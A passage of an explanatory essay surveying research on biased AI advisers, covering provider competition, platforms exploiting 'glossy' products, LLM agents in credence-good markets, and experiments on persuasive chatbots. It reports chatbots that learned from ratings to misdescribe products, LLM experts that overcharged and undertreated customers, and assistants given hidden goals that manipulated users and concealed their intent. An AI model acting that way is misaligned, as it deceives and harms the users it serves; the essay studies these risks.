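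The simplest theorem covers a user who tests all the systems and then uses only the best one. Suppose she ends up worse off than she would be with a perfectly aligned adviser. Any provider could then win her over by copying what that adviser would do. In equilibrium no provider gains by changing its system, so every provider must like the current outcome at least as much as the aligned one. The current outcome must therefore score at least as high on any weighted average of their objectives, including the average that matches the user's own objective. This contradicts the assumption that she is worse off. If the average matches her objective only to within ε, she can fall short of the aligned outcome by at most 2ε.

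Two other theorems cover a user who consults every system before each decision. One gives the same guarantee, provided that a perfectly aligned adviser could lead her to exactly the best choice. The other requires only that such an adviser could tell her roughly how good each option is. It also allows for a less than fully rational user, who states her honest view at every turn and chooses better options more often than worse ones, but not always the best. However, it assumes that her information and the systems' information overlap, so that neither becomes much more useful once she has the other.

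The guarantee in this last theorem is weak in practice because it improves very slowly as the conversation gets longer. With two options, the theorem guarantees that she can judge each option to within 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 only after more than six trillion rounds of messages. Real conversations may do far better than this worst case, but the theorem does not show that they will.

The providers also have to take account of one another. Collina and colleagues describe a judge who hears from a prosecutor and a defence lawyer when two-thirds of defendants are guilty. The two lawyers' objectives add up exactly to the judge's own. But if each lawyer prepares evidence as if the other did not exist, the prosecutor reveals nothing, since the judge would convict by default, and the defence reveals just enough to get all the innocent and half the guilty acquitted. The judge then reaches the right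 verdict two-thirds of the time, which is no better than convicting everyone. Similarly, asking three chatbots instead of one may not help if their providers designed them without regard to competitors.

To check the theory, Collina and colleagues computed the equilibria of small simulated markets with up to six advisers, in which the user had no information of her own and each adviser sent a single message. Even in the worst equilibrium for her, the user never did worse than the theoretical limit, and she usually did better. In most cases, adding a second adviser helped her considerably.

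They also tested whether the averaging condition is realistic by having a language model rate 1,000 moral scenarios under different prompts. One prompt stood in for the user, and 100 rewordings of it stood in for imperfectly aligned systems. The best weighted combination of the 100 had about 52% less squared error than the best single one. When the target was real people's average film ratings, the reduction was over 70%. Combinations of nine language models also matched individual respondents to opinion surveys better than any single model did.

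This is weak evidence about commercial bias. Rewording a prompt produces fairly random errors, which tend to cancel out, but sponsors' interests may all bias advice in the same direction. The tests also measured average error, whereas the theorems require a small gap for every possible outcome.

### When competition does not protect the user

Competition can fail completely when providers share an interest. Suppose several providers advise users about the $10 product, and each benefits from every sale, whichever assistant recommended it. If they all recommend it to 60 users in 100, none has a reason to change. A more honest provider would attract all the users, but it would benefit from fewer sales. Users gain nothing whether there are two providers or ten. Advice about how strictly governments should regulate AI could have the same problem, since every provider might prefer light rules.

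Providers' biases can also partly overlap. Suppose two travel assistants are each sponsored by a different hotel, and each provider values a booking at its sponsor's hotel at $30 more than the traveller gains from it. Averaged across the two providers, this adds $15 to the value of booking either hotel, which favours booking over staying at home but doesn't favour one hotel over the other. If staying at home might be the traveller's best option, the theorem guarantees only that she will do at most $15 worse than with an aligned adviser.

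In the model, providers care about what the user does, not whose system she uses. That fits a drug company, but many providers of assistants would earn a commission only on sales made through their own system. Competition could then improve advice even if all providers share an interest in selling the same product. A provider that recommended the $10 product to 29 unsuited users instead of 30 would win every customer. Its competitors would have to go down to 28, and so on until the product was recommended only to people it suits. But users would have to notice small differences in the quality of advice, which is often difficult even after they have bought the product.

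Differences between users' goals create another problem, which *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) studies by extending the model to many users. If providers can offer each user a different model, they compete for each user separately. Under a version of the averaging condition, every user then does nearly as well as with an aligned adviser. But if each provider has to offer everyone the same model, as with models that anyone can download, that condition is not enough. In one equilibrium, providers reveal essentially nothing to anyone, to prevent some users from making choices the providers dislike. A stricter condition, with some further assumptions, can restore the guarantee, but adding one user with unusual preferences can break it again.

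So personalisation can help users when providers compete. But the aligned adviser in this comparison knows only what every provider knows. If one provider has learned something useful from months of a user's conversations, the theorem doesn't guarantee that she will benefit from it.

Both papers on competition assume that providers reach an equilibrium, which can be very hard to compute, and that users interpret the advice correctly. They also assume that providers commit to their systems, but Collina and colleagues acknowledge that cheap talk, which involves no commitment, may become the better model as AI agents remember more and change over time.

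### Accurate advice that discourages people from checking

Even accurate advice from a neutral adviser can lead to worse decisions if people then find out less for themselves. Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, model a person who receives free advice, decides how much more information to pay for, and then acts.

In one of their examples, a doctor has to decide whether to treat a patient. Treatment is worth 3 points for the 10% of patients with a severe condition, 1 point for the 30% with a mild one, and −3 points for the other 60%, whom it harms. Not treating is worth zero. Without AI, the doctor pays for tests. Her decisions are worth an average of 0.364 points per patient, and subtracting 0.244 for the tests leaves 0.120.

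Now suppose an AI system correctly identifies every severe case. The doctor treats those patients, which is worth an average of 0.300 points across all patients. Treatment would help one in three of the remaining patients a little and harm the others a lot. Testing them is no longer worthwhile because there are no severe cases left to find, so she stops testing and leaves them all untreated, including those with the mild condition. The average value of her decisions falls by 17.6%, from 0.364 to 0.300.

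The doctor benefits overall, because she saves more on tests than she loses in decision quality, but her patients do not. A traveller who stops comparing hotels after asking an assistant gets a worse room, but unlike the patients, she also saves effort. The harm is therefore clearest when one person does the checking and another lives with the decision. But Chen and colleagues also give an example, with a different formula for the cost of information, in which the person doing the checking loses overall.

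This cannot happen when there are only two possibilities, such as a product that either suits the user or does not. With more possibilities, advice can also direct the user's attention to the wrong place. In a second example, a person sorts cases into three categories worth 30 points per correct answer and a routine category worth 5. Advice that often makes the routine category look more likely draws attention away from the 30-point categories. This lowers decision quality slightly, by about 0.6%.

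As advice becomes more informative, people's decisions can get worse before they get better. Perfect advice would make checking unnecessary, but good, imperfect advice can convince people to stop checking without being accurate enough to replace what they would have found. Making advice easier to understand can also worsen decisions, for much the same reason.

The adviser in this model has nothing to sell. A provider that did could exploit the same effect without saying anything false. Its assistant could tell a traveller just enough about one good room that she stops looking for a cheaper one. An evaluation that checked only whether the assistant's statements were true would miss this. Chen and colleagues recommend also recording how much people keep testing, searching and verifying after they receive AI advice.

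## What happens when users cannot judge quality until late, or ever?

A traveller who has stopped comparing hotels still sees her room when she arrives. If it is bad, she may stop using the assistant that recommended it, which gives the provider a reason not to sell its recommendations. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, made this argument in a Conversations with Tyler interview, *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025). According to Search Engine Journal, he said that taking payment to rank a worse hotel above a better one would be "probably catastrophic for your relationship with ChatGPT".

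The threat of leaving works only if the traveller discovers that a hotel she never visited was better, blames the assistant, and has a better assistant to switch to.

In *Toward User-Centered Agentic Recommendation*, Zheng, Hong and colleagues (2026) calculate how much experience a user's agent needs to correct for platforms' exaggeration. In their model, the agent asks several platforms for a recommendation, and each reports how well its item suits the user but can exaggerate. She learns the true value only of the item she picks. The agent records how much each platform has exaggerated to her before and subtracts that from the platform's next claim. Without these records, there is an equilibrium in which every platform claims a perfect fit and the agent can only pick at random.

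But each record takes a purchase to fill. Suppose the user's old platform always gives her items worth 0.5. Her agent now compares it with 19 others, one offering items worth 1 and the rest offering items worth nothing. All 20 claim a value of 1. Even after the agent finds the best platform, it has no reason to prefer that platform to untested ones that make the same claim. Over her first ten purchases, the user averages at most 0.15, compared with the 0.5 she would have got by staying with her old platform.

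The number of purchases needed to guarantee a benefit grows in proportion to the number of platforms. Someone who orders lunch every day may make enough purchases, but few people take out enough mortgages to learn which adviser exaggerates. In a test on Amazon data, the records helped correct exaggeration, but users still did worse on average than with their original platform.

### Products that look good at first

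Zheng and colleagues assume that the user sees an item's exact value as soon as she uses it. In *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation*, Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2025) study what happens when she finds out slowly. A platform offers her one product at a time and sets the price. Each product is either good or bad. A good product never produces bad news, while an ordinary bad one eventually produces news that proves it is bad. But some bad products are *glossy*: something about them hides the bad news for a while. For example, a mobile game might have beautiful graphics and easy early levels, and a credit card might have costs that arrive later. When the gloss wears off, bad news starts to arrive as it would for any other bad product.

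The user and the platform both see whether bad news has arrived, and both know that some bad products are glossy, but before AI neither knows which ones. With AI, the platform can tell which products start out glossy from how similar customers reacted to them. Acemoglu and colleagues assume for simplicity that good products are never glossy, so the platform knows that every glossy product is bad. The user does not realise that the platform can tell, so she infers nothing from what it offers her.

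In other respects she reasons correctly. Let μ be her belief that a product is good, λ the chance that a bad product is still glossy, and γ the rate at which bad news arrives about a bad product that has no gloss. While she hears no bad news, μ rises at the rate μ(1 − μ)(1 − λ)γ. Her belief moves fastest when she is most unsure, and more slowly when gloss might explain the lack of bad news. The platform charges what she thinks the product is worth, so the price rises with her confidence.

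A simplified example shows what the platform does with its knowledge. Suppose an app is worth $30 a month if it is good and nothing if it is bad. Half of all apps are good, a quarter are bad and glossy, and a quarter are bad and plain. After one month, a user can tell that a plain bad app is bad, but she can't tell that a glossy one is. She pays $15 for the first month because the app has an even chance of being good. If she finds no problem that month, she can rule out the plain bad apps. Two-thirds of the remaining apps are good, so she then pays $20.

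The platform has one glossy app and one plain app, and a year to sell them. It knows that the glossy app is bad and that the plain one has a two-thirds chance of being good. If the user discovers that the first app it sells her is bad, the platform offers her the other.

If gloss lasts all year, the glossy app earns $15 in the first month and $20 in each of the other 11, and the user never finds out that it isn't good. If gloss lasts only one month, she finds out after two months. Only good apps survive longer than that, so their price rises to $30.

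| How long gloss lasts | First offer | Platform earns | User's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All year | Glossy app | $235 | −$235 |
| All year | Plain app | $233 | $7 |
| One month | Glossy app | $223 | −$23 |
| One month | Plain app | $240 | $0 |

When the gloss lasts a long time, the platform starts with the glossy app, which earns it less than $2 extra and costs the user about $242. When the gloss is short-lived, the platform starts with the plain app, which is also better for the user.

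Without AI, the platform could not tell the apps apart, and users would break even on average because they would pay the average value of an app. If the platform has two apps drawn at random and AI shows it which are glossy, the average user gains about $4 when gloss lasts a month and loses about $45 when it lasts all year. Acemoglu and colleagues prove more generally that AI always raises the platform's profit. They also prove that AI helps users if gloss fades fast enough, but reduces both the users' gain and the total gain if gloss fades slowly enough.

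A larger choice of products can make users worse off because the platform chooses for them and looks for a glossy product. Extra products ordinarily can't hurt customers who choose for themselves. With two apps, there is a 44% chance that at least one is glossy, and with ten apps the chance is 94%. If gloss lasts all year, the average user's loss therefore grows from $45 with two apps to about $90 with three and $215 with ten. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that adding products also hurts users in their model when gloss fades slowly, users start with similar opinions of every product, and there are already enough products.

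Training can teach a chatbot to make products sound better than they are, even if the provider doesn't intend it. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained shopping chatbots on ratings from simulated customers. The chatbot could see each product's features, but the customers had to rely on what it told them. When customers rated the chatbot right after the conversation, its ratings rose during training while the customers' actual results got worse. In the main experiment, customers ended up worse off on average than if they had bought nothing. One chatbot told a customer who wanted an 8K television that two of the three on offer had that resolution, when none did.

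Liang and colleagues then let the simulated customers see how a purchase would turn out before they rated the chatbot. Ratings and results now improved together. The chatbots were small (Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B) and another language model played the customers during training, but a study with real participants also favoured the delayed ratings. The method requires that someone can show the customer a realistic outcome, which is easier for a television's resolution than for a pension plan.

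There is also some evidence of gloss in people's relationships with AI systems. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, a 2025 experiment, randomly assigned people to AI systems that either sought or avoided a relationship with them. The relationship-seeking systems made people feel about 2.5 percentage points more positive in the moment, but that benefit shrank over repeated sessions, and people's psychosocial health did not improve. People stayed attached even as the systems' appeal declined. If this is common, users may stay with a product after its gloss has gone, unlike users in the glossiness model, who leave as soon as they get bad news.

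### Would a more suspicious user be safe?

The user in the glossiness model never asks why the platform chose a particular product for her. If she did, she could treat any product other than the one she already thought best as a trick. Acemoglu and colleagues note that this would be an equilibrium, in which the platform could not use what it knows about gloss. The platform could no longer manipulate her, but it also could no longer steer her away from bad products, which benefits her when gloss is short-lived.

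Acemoglu and colleagues think most users do not understand what platforms can now infer, so they regard the naive user as realistic. *A Model of Behavioral Manipulation* (2023), a longer working paper by Acemoglu, Ali Makhdoumi and colleagues, leaves open whether manipulation would last once people got used to AI, and what would happen if a platform served both naive and sophisticated users. It also leaves out competition. Makhdoumi suggests in *How AI Could Potentially Manipulate Consumers* (Duke University's Fuqua School of Business) that competition could even make the problem worse, since a user who joins several platforms gives each of them the data to exploit her.

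Suspicion also does little to help a user when looking further takes effort. *Algorithm Transparency and Search Manipulation* (Boleslavsky, Jungbauer and Shadmehr, 2026) models a platform that sells a familiar product and a more profitable new one. The platform knows which suits the customer better and decides which she sees first. She cannot see how it decides, but she reasons correctly about its incentives. There is always an equilibrium in which the platform shows everyone the more profitable product first, so she learns nothing from the order.

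Suppose a familiar product is worth $60 to a customer, and a new one is equally likely to be worth $100 or nothing, so it is worth $50 on average. She sees the new one first, and moving on to the familiar one would take $15 worth of effort, leaving her with $45. If the reviews don't settle whether the new product suits her, she buys it. Another customer, who has no time to look further, buys it whatever the reviews say and on average does $10 worse than with the familiar product, though neither customer has been deceived. Making the algorithm transparent helps customers in some cases and hurts them in others, because the platform can then use the order in which it shows products to persuade as well as to steer.

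Sophisticated buyers can also lose when the seller manipulates other people. *Flexible Demand Manipulation* (Dai and Koh, 2024) studies targeted advertising that raises what people are willing to pay without making the product any better for them. Its main example is again a market where buyers' values are spread evenly from $0 to $100 and a monopolist charges $50. If the seller designs advertising to maximise its revenue net of advertising costs, the price rises to about $82, and the advertising persuades people with somewhat lower values to pay that much. Buyers who already valued the product above $82 need no persuading, but they now pay $32 more.

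The same tool can help most buyers if someone uses it on their behalf. Advertising designed to benefit consumers would target people who place a low value on the product, so that the seller could win many extra customers by cutting its price to about $27. The people it persuaded would pay slightly more than the product was worth to them, and everyone else would get a bargain. This resembles the buyer-friendly grouping in the pricing models, but it misleads some buyers to benefit the rest.

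### Services whose buyer never finds out

Gloss eventually wears off. With a *credence good*, the buyer may never learn whether she needed what she bought. Car repairs, medical treatment, and legal and financial advice are standard examples. A driver can tell that her car runs again, but not whether it needed the new gearbox. The expert who diagnoses the problem also sells the solution, which allows three kinds of fraud:

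- *Undertreatment* means doing too little to solve the problem.
- *Overtreatment* means doing more than the problem requires.
- *Overcharging* means billing for more than the expert did.

A car owner whose mechanic does too little will notice that the problem is still there, but one who is overcharged or sold unnecessary repairs has a working car and sees no reason to complain.

Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, use a small market to show how each kind of fraud arises. It works like four garages competing for four drivers. Each driver's car is equally likely to have a small or a big fault, and the driver can't tell which. A minor repair costs the garage $2 and fixes only small faults, while a major repair costs $6 and fixes both. A working car is worth $10 to the driver, and a driver who stays away keeps $1.60. Garages post whole-dollar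 prices for the two repairs, and a driver who chooses a garage must accept its diagnosis and pay its bill.

With no rules, a selfish garage always does the minor repair and charges for the major one. Drivers expect this, so they will pay at most $3 for a 50% chance of a working car, which is worth $5 on average. Competition lowers the price of a major repair to $3, and half the cars stay broken.

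*Verifiability* means that the customer can see which treatment she received, so the expert can't bill for a different one. When repairs are verifiable, a selfish garage does whichever repair has the higher markup, whatever the fault. Suppose a minor repair costs the garage $2 and a major one $6. At prices of $4 and $7, the markups are $2 and $1, so every car gets the minor repair. At $3 and $7, both markups are $1, and the garage gains nothing from a false diagnosis. A driver who understands this can judge a garage's honesty from its price list, and competition leads garages to choose equal markups.

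*Liability* means that the expert must solve the problem, so undertreatment is no longer possible. A selfish garage does the minor repair whenever that is enough, since it is cheaper, but still bills for a major one. Drivers know they will always pay the price of a major repair, and competition brings that price down to $5.

| Rule | Predicted prices, minor / major | Driver's average gain | Garage's average gain per driver | Total for four drivers |
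|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Any / $3 | $2 | $1 | $12 |
| Verifiability | $3 / $7 | $5 | $1 | $24 |
| Liability | Any / $5 | $5 | $1 | $24 |

Both rules double the total gain. Under liability, garages give a false bill to every driver whose car has a small fault, but this only transfers money from drivers to garages, and competition returns it to drivers. These predictions hold only if garages undercut one another and drivers think carefully about incentives.

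### Language models as experts and customers

Erlei and Meub tested whether AI agents behave this way. Copies of OpenAI's language model GPT-5.1 played all four experts and four customers, under neutral labels instead of "garage" and "driver". The researchers gave some experts no objective and told others to maximise their own payoff, to care only about fairness between themselves and the customer, or to maximise the two sides' combined payoff. They ran 50 markets per condition with a single round and 15 per condition with 16 rounds.

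In the single-round markets with no rules, experts given a selfish objective or no objective always planned to provide the cheap treatment and charge the high price. Their high prices averaged $7 to $8, far above the predicted $3, and no customer bought from them. Only experts told to maximise the combined payoff attracted customers, but they set prices so low that they lost money.

Under verifiability, customers avoided the experts who had no reason to cheat and bought from those who did. Selfish experts charged about $5 and $9, with equal markups, so neither treatment was more profitable for them. No customer bought from them, although buying had an expected gain of $3. Experts with no objective charged about $4 and $7, which made the cheap treatment more profitable, and they planned to give it to everyone. Every customer bought from them, for an expected gain of $1, although staying away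 was worth $1.60. The customers seem to have looked at how low the prices were without considering which treatment those prices would lead an expert to provide.

Liability brought every customer into the market, as the theory predicts, but did not bring prices down. Experts given a selfish objective or no objective charged about $8, the highest whole-dollar price that still leaves a customer better off than staying away. Of the $6 that an average treatment creates, the customer got $2 and the expert $4, whereas the theory predicts $5 for the customer and $1 for the expert. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) reports similar results from earlier simulations, with full participation under liability and prices mostly near $8.

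Over 16 rounds, experts cut their prices and most customers started buying. The table compares these markets with human markets playing the same game in a 2011 experiment by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter. All the markets had no rules, and customers could not recognise individual experts. Efficiency is the gain over a market with no trade, as a share of the maximum possible gain.

| | People | No objective | Selfish | Fairness | Combined payoff |
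|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers who buy | 73% | 77% | 67% | 100% | 100% |
| Average price paid | $5.35 | $4.66 | $3.95 | $4.37 | $3.43 |
| Big problems undertreated | 73% | almost 100% | 100% | 2% | 6% |
| Overcharging rate | 79% | 62% | 99% | 4% | 7% |
| Customers per active expert | 1.5 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 3.9 | 3.5 |
| Efficiency | 13% | 47% | 50% | 89% | 87% |

People cheated often, but the AI experts cheated nearly always or hardly ever, depending on a sentence in their instructions. AI customers also tended to choose the cheapest expert, so one expert often served most of the market.

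The efficiency figures exaggerate the difference between people and AI agents. Human experts could earn $1.60 by sitting out, while AI experts got nothing, so the human markets had to earn more to reach the same efficiency. Total income per round was almost the same, at $14.28 for people and $14.60 for AI agents with no objective.

With selfish experts, the four customers together earned $160 over 16 rounds when they could not recognise experts and $55 when they could, even though recognition should make it easier to punish dishonest experts. Most of this gap is probably luck. These experts always gave the cheap treatment, which solved a customer's problem only if it was small. Average earnings imply that about 69% of buyers had small problems without recognition and 48% with it, although the design set the chance at 50%. At 50% in both cases, customers would have earned about $79 without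 recognition and $67 with it, less than the $102 they would have kept by staying out of the market.

When experts had no objective, being recognisable probably did help customers. It reduced undertreatment from almost 100% to 87%, and the same correction puts customers' earnings at about $71 instead of $41, which is still less than they would have earned by staying out. Bad advice did not drive customers away, even though those who were undertreated could see that their problem was unsolved. They kept coming back once prices were low enough, and because all four experts had the same instructions, there was no honest competitor to reward.

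Erlei and Meub also conclude that verifiability is much less reliable for AI agents than for people. Among people who could not recognise individual experts, it raised efficiency from 13% to 34%. For AI experts with no objective, efficiency fell from 47% to 9%. The mix of problems probably explains this fall too, since the earnings imply that 63% of customers had small problems without verifiability and only 40% with it. If the share had been 50% in both conditions, verifiability would have raised total income slightly, from about $10.70 to $11.90 a round, because more customers took part. Even with verifiability, though, these experts dishonestly undertreated practically every big problem.

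Verifiability did make honesty more profitable. Without it, experts told to care about fairness roughly broke even. With it, they earned $0.85 a round, more than selfish experts ($0.54) or those with no objective ($0.69). This would give a provider some reason to instruct its agent to be fair. Customers in these simulations could not see the agents' instructions. In Erlei's earlier study, human customers trusted AI experts less than human ones when they could not see the AI's objective. When they could see it, human experts who cared about their customers could win business from selfish ones by letting an AI system make their decisions.

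## How far can a chatbot steer people, and does knowing them help it?

The AI customers in Erlei and Meub's markets mostly chose by price. People who ask an assistant for advice also read its descriptions of the options, which gives the provider another way to influence their choices. Recent experiments have measured the strength of this influence and whether it grows when the assistant has data about the person.

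### Choosing a book with a biased assistant

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 regular e-book readers in the United States to pick one book from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles, which cost $7.40 on average. Participants believed they would receive the book they picked. After collecting the data, the researchers found that they could not deliver the books, so they paid people the price of their book instead. This can't have affected anyone's choice, since the choices had already been made.

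A fifth of the books that people saw were "sponsored". The researchers picked these at random, so they were on average neither better nor worse than the rest. Each participant used one of five versions of the shop:

- *Search*: an ordinary search page put sponsored books at the top of the results, without labelling them.
- *Chat with placement*: a chatbot showed the sponsored books first but described every book neutrally.
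- *Chat with persuasion*: the chatbot had instructions to persuade people to choose sponsored books.
- *Persuasion with labels*: the chatbot had the same instructions, but participants got a warning that it would promote some products, and sponsored books carried a label.
- *Hidden persuasion*: the chatbot had instructions to persuade people without letting them notice.

The chatbots ran on five leading models of the time (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek v3.2 and Qwen3 235b). Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any promotion and, if so, which books they thought were promoted. Their detection score was the share of the books they named that were sponsored, or zero if they had noticed nothing.

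| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Average detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat with placement | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat with persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Persuasion with labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Hidden persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time, so putting these books at the top of the search results had almost no effect. Replacing the search page with a neutral chatbot made no statistically significant difference either. Instructing the chatbot to persuade, however, changed the choices of about 34 in every 100 people compared with the neutral chatbot. The five models did not differ significantly, so a user could not have avoided the effect by switching between them.

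The labels and the warning lowered the share of participants who chose a sponsored book from 61.2% to 55.5%, but the difference is not statistically significant. The published standard errors are compatible with anything from a fall of about 12 percentage points to a rise of about one. Labels may help a little, but even a 12-point fall would leave nearly half of participants choosing a sponsored book. The comparison is also slightly weaker than the others because the researchers tested the unlabelled version in January 2026 and the labelled one in a separate study in February.

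Most people who failed to identify the promoted books had not noticed any promotion at all. Only 22.3% of those who used the openly persuasive chatbot reported any bias, but about 80% of the books they named were sponsored. Oddly, the detection score reached only 35.1% when the sponsored books carried labels. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw the label as a fact about the book and did not connect it with the chatbot's advice. If so, some may have known which books were sponsored and still thought the chatbot was impartial.

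The researchers also had three language models classify how the chatbots described each book, after checking that the models agreed closely with human readers. The persuasive chatbots wrote 67 more words about a sponsored book than about an unsponsored one. They used superlatives and emotional language 96 percentage points more often for sponsored books, and connected the book to the reader's stated tastes 65 points more often. They also made claims about a book's reputation that the catalogue could not confirm 43 points more often. Demonstrably false claims were much rarer, with a gap of 3 points.

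The chatbot praised sponsored books almost every time, so the data cannot show how much praise contributed. Among the other tactics, playing down the alternatives predicted success best. Readers were about 21 points more likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot added caveats and warnings only to unsponsored books than when it treated both kinds alike. The difference was 19 points when it gave the alternatives only a flat, minimal description, and 12 points when it linked the sponsored book to the reader's tastes. These are correlations, because the models chose their own tactics in each conversation. Still, a check for false statements would miss much of this behavior. A travel assistant could play down the old hotel room in the same way, by describing it briefly and flatly.

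When the chatbot had to hide its intentions, it used most of these tactics less and kept about 40% of the extra influence it had gained from persuasion. Hiding its intentions also halved the detection score, so a provider worried about its reputation might accept the loss of influence.

### Were the steered readers worse off?

After choosing a book, participants could keep it or take $1 in cash. Between 30.3% and 38.7% kept the book, depending on the version of the shop, and none of the differences between versions were statistically significant. The researchers then explained the experiment, revealed which books were sponsored, and let everyone choose again. Most people who had kept their book still wanted it. The share who kept their book fell by 1.2 percentage points after search, 3.2 points after chat with placement, and about 5 points after each kind of persuasion.

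Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots created genuine conviction. If the chatbots had only pressured people into choosing books they didn't want, more people should have taken the dollar. This is a fair argument, and the experiment's design helps explain the result. The chatbot's search tool returned the five books that best matched a request, one of them sponsored at random, so the chatbot mostly steered people from one suitable book to another.

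But the test measures harm against the wrong baseline. It shows whether the reader values the book at more than $1, not whether she prefers it to the one she would otherwise have chosen. Suppose the chatbot persuades her to take a book worth $3 to her instead of one worth $6. She is offered only the dollar, not the other book, so she keeps the book both before and after learning of the steering, and she is still $3 worse off. The traveller who pays $190 for the better hotel room is in a similar position.

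The drop of 5 points is also larger than it looks, because only about a third of participants had kept their book. Roughly one in seven of those who had kept it changed their minds. The average includes people who had picked an unsponsored book and had less reason to reconsider. If all the change in the openly persuasive version came from people with sponsored books, nearly a quarter of those who had kept one gave it up.

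Annoyance probably explains part of the drop, however. Some people gave up their books even after using the neutral chatbot, which had not argued for anything. People in the labelled version also changed their minds as often as those in the other persuasive versions, although they had known about the sponsorship from the start. They may have been reacting more to the researchers' account of manipulation than to anything they had learned about the book.

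So the experiment shows little financial harm, but participants had little to lose, because they paid nothing and the sponsored books were no worse than the others. Real customers pay for what they buy, and a sponsor has most reason to pay for promotion when its profit on each sale is high. The results are more worrying about whether people got a fair choice. Someone can be happy with a book and still have chosen it because a chatbot deliberately played down the others. Participants rated shopping by chat more highly than search, but they were no more confident that their book suited them.

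### Steering people towards harmful options

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a chatbot could also move people towards options that were clearly bad for them. Each of 233 people worked through three hypothetical decisions with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. About half made financial decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy, and the rest made emotional ones, such as how to respond to criticism at work.

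Each scenario gave the user's needs and four options, one of which was best. The bad financial options were a product with signs of being a scam, one with unnecessary features that exceeded the budget, and one with a low initial price but high long-term fees. The bad emotional options were withdrawing from the problem, venting without trying to solve it, and blaming oneself.

Participants talked to one of three assistants. The neutral one had instructions to help the user. The manipulative one had a secret scoring system that awarded it 100 points if the user chose a particular harmful option, 50 for another harmful option and nothing for the best one. The third had the same secret scoring system and a list of 11 psychological tactics, including flattery, false urgency and guilt. Participants rated every option out of ten before and after a conversation of at least ten turns, and the highest-rated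 option counted as their choice.

| Decision and assistant | Moved to the best option | Stayed with the best option | Stayed with a harmful option | Moved to a harmful option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial, neutral | 31.7% | 16.7% | 23.3% | 28.3% |
| Financial, manipulative | 5.3% | 9.6% | 23.7% | 61.4% |
| Financial, manipulative with tactics | 4.4% | 11.4% | 24.6% | 59.6% |
| Emotional, neutral | 28.2% | 37.6% | 21.4% | 12.8% |
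| Emotional, manipulative | 11.7% | 25.2% | 20.7% | 42.3% |
| Emotional, manipulative with tactics | 13.0% | 26.8% | 18.7% | 41.5% |

These figures come from the paper's detailed results. The abstract gives slightly higher figures for harmful financial shifts, 35.8% with the neutral assistant and 62.3% with the manipulative one.

The manipulative assistants roughly doubled harmful shifts in financial decisions and tripled them in emotional ones. The manipulative assistant secretly promoted a financial product, and the product's average rating rose from 5.5 to 7.0 out of ten. Its rating barely changed with the neutral assistant. The 1.5-point increase was moderate, but it was often enough to change which option people rated highest.

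The harmful shifts in the last column include moves from one bad option to another, which may have left people no worse off. No group decided without an assistant, so it is hard to tell whether the 28.3% who made a harmful financial shift with the neutral assistant got bad advice or changed their minds while thinking about the decision. The decisions were also hypothetical, and people may defend their own budget more carefully than an imaginary user's. But Sabour and colleagues excluded people with a current physical or mental illness, who could be easier to steer than the participants.

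The list of tactics made no difference to the number of harmful shifts, but it may have made the manipulation easier to notice. In the financial scenarios, 29% of participants mentioned signs of an ulterior motive when the manipulative assistant had the list, compared with 13% when it didn't, although the groups were too small to be confident of that difference. More than three-quarters of people in every group still called their assistant helpful.

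A much larger study reached a similar conclusion about tactics. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The model secretly argued for one side of a public policy question, one of two investment funds or one of two food supplements. In one version, the researchers told it to use manipulative tactics such as appeals to fear and guilt. In another, they gave it the same goal without those instructions and told it not to deceive people. A third group read cards with one-sided arguments instead of talking to the model.

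Participants then made decisions they believed were real. For example, they could stake a bonus of about $1 on the investment strategy they had just chosen. The sum is small, but this test goes further than asking people for their opinions.

In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's responses contained a manipulative tactic when it was instructed to use such tactics, compared with 8.8% when it was not. Yet the two versions were equally effective at changing people's views and getting them to sign a petition. In the investment task, the version instructed to manipulate was better at strengthening views people already held, but not at reversing their views or getting them to invest. Conversations that contained appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to change people's minds, while those that maligned other groups were more likely to. Manipulation can be wrong even when it fails,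 but these results suggest that counting a model's manipulative phrases is a poor way to predict its effect on people.

The model was most effective on investments and least effective on supplements, where people found it repetitive and less helpful. In the supplement task, the version without manipulative instructions was even less likely than the cards to strengthen people's existing preferences. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the model's safeguards on health topics may have made it stick more closely to the information it was given. They also offer a more innocent explanation for the investment results, that discussing the funds helped people understand them, so a change of mind towards the chatbot's goal is not always a loss for the user.

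Results from one country may not apply to another. Participants in India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. Both studies suggest, though, that a provider needs little expertise to steer users. Given only a hidden goal, the model produced effective arguments.

### Does personal data make a chatbot more persuasive?

Sabour and colleagues gave all three of their assistants, including the neutral one, each participant's scores on a short personality test, so their experiment can't show whether this information made manipulation more effective. They also looked for people who were unusually easy to steer, and reported that lower self-esteem was associated with more harmful shifts in financial decisions. But for each type of decision they tested more than 20 traits and circumstances and found only one statistically significant result, about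 as many as chance alone would produce.

Early evidence for personalised persuasion came from written messages. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT write advertisements, political appeals and health messages to suit traits such as personality and political orientation. They found that these messages could change people's attitudes and intentions. However, intentions are easier to change than purchases, and a reader cannot argue with an advertisement as they can with a chatbot.

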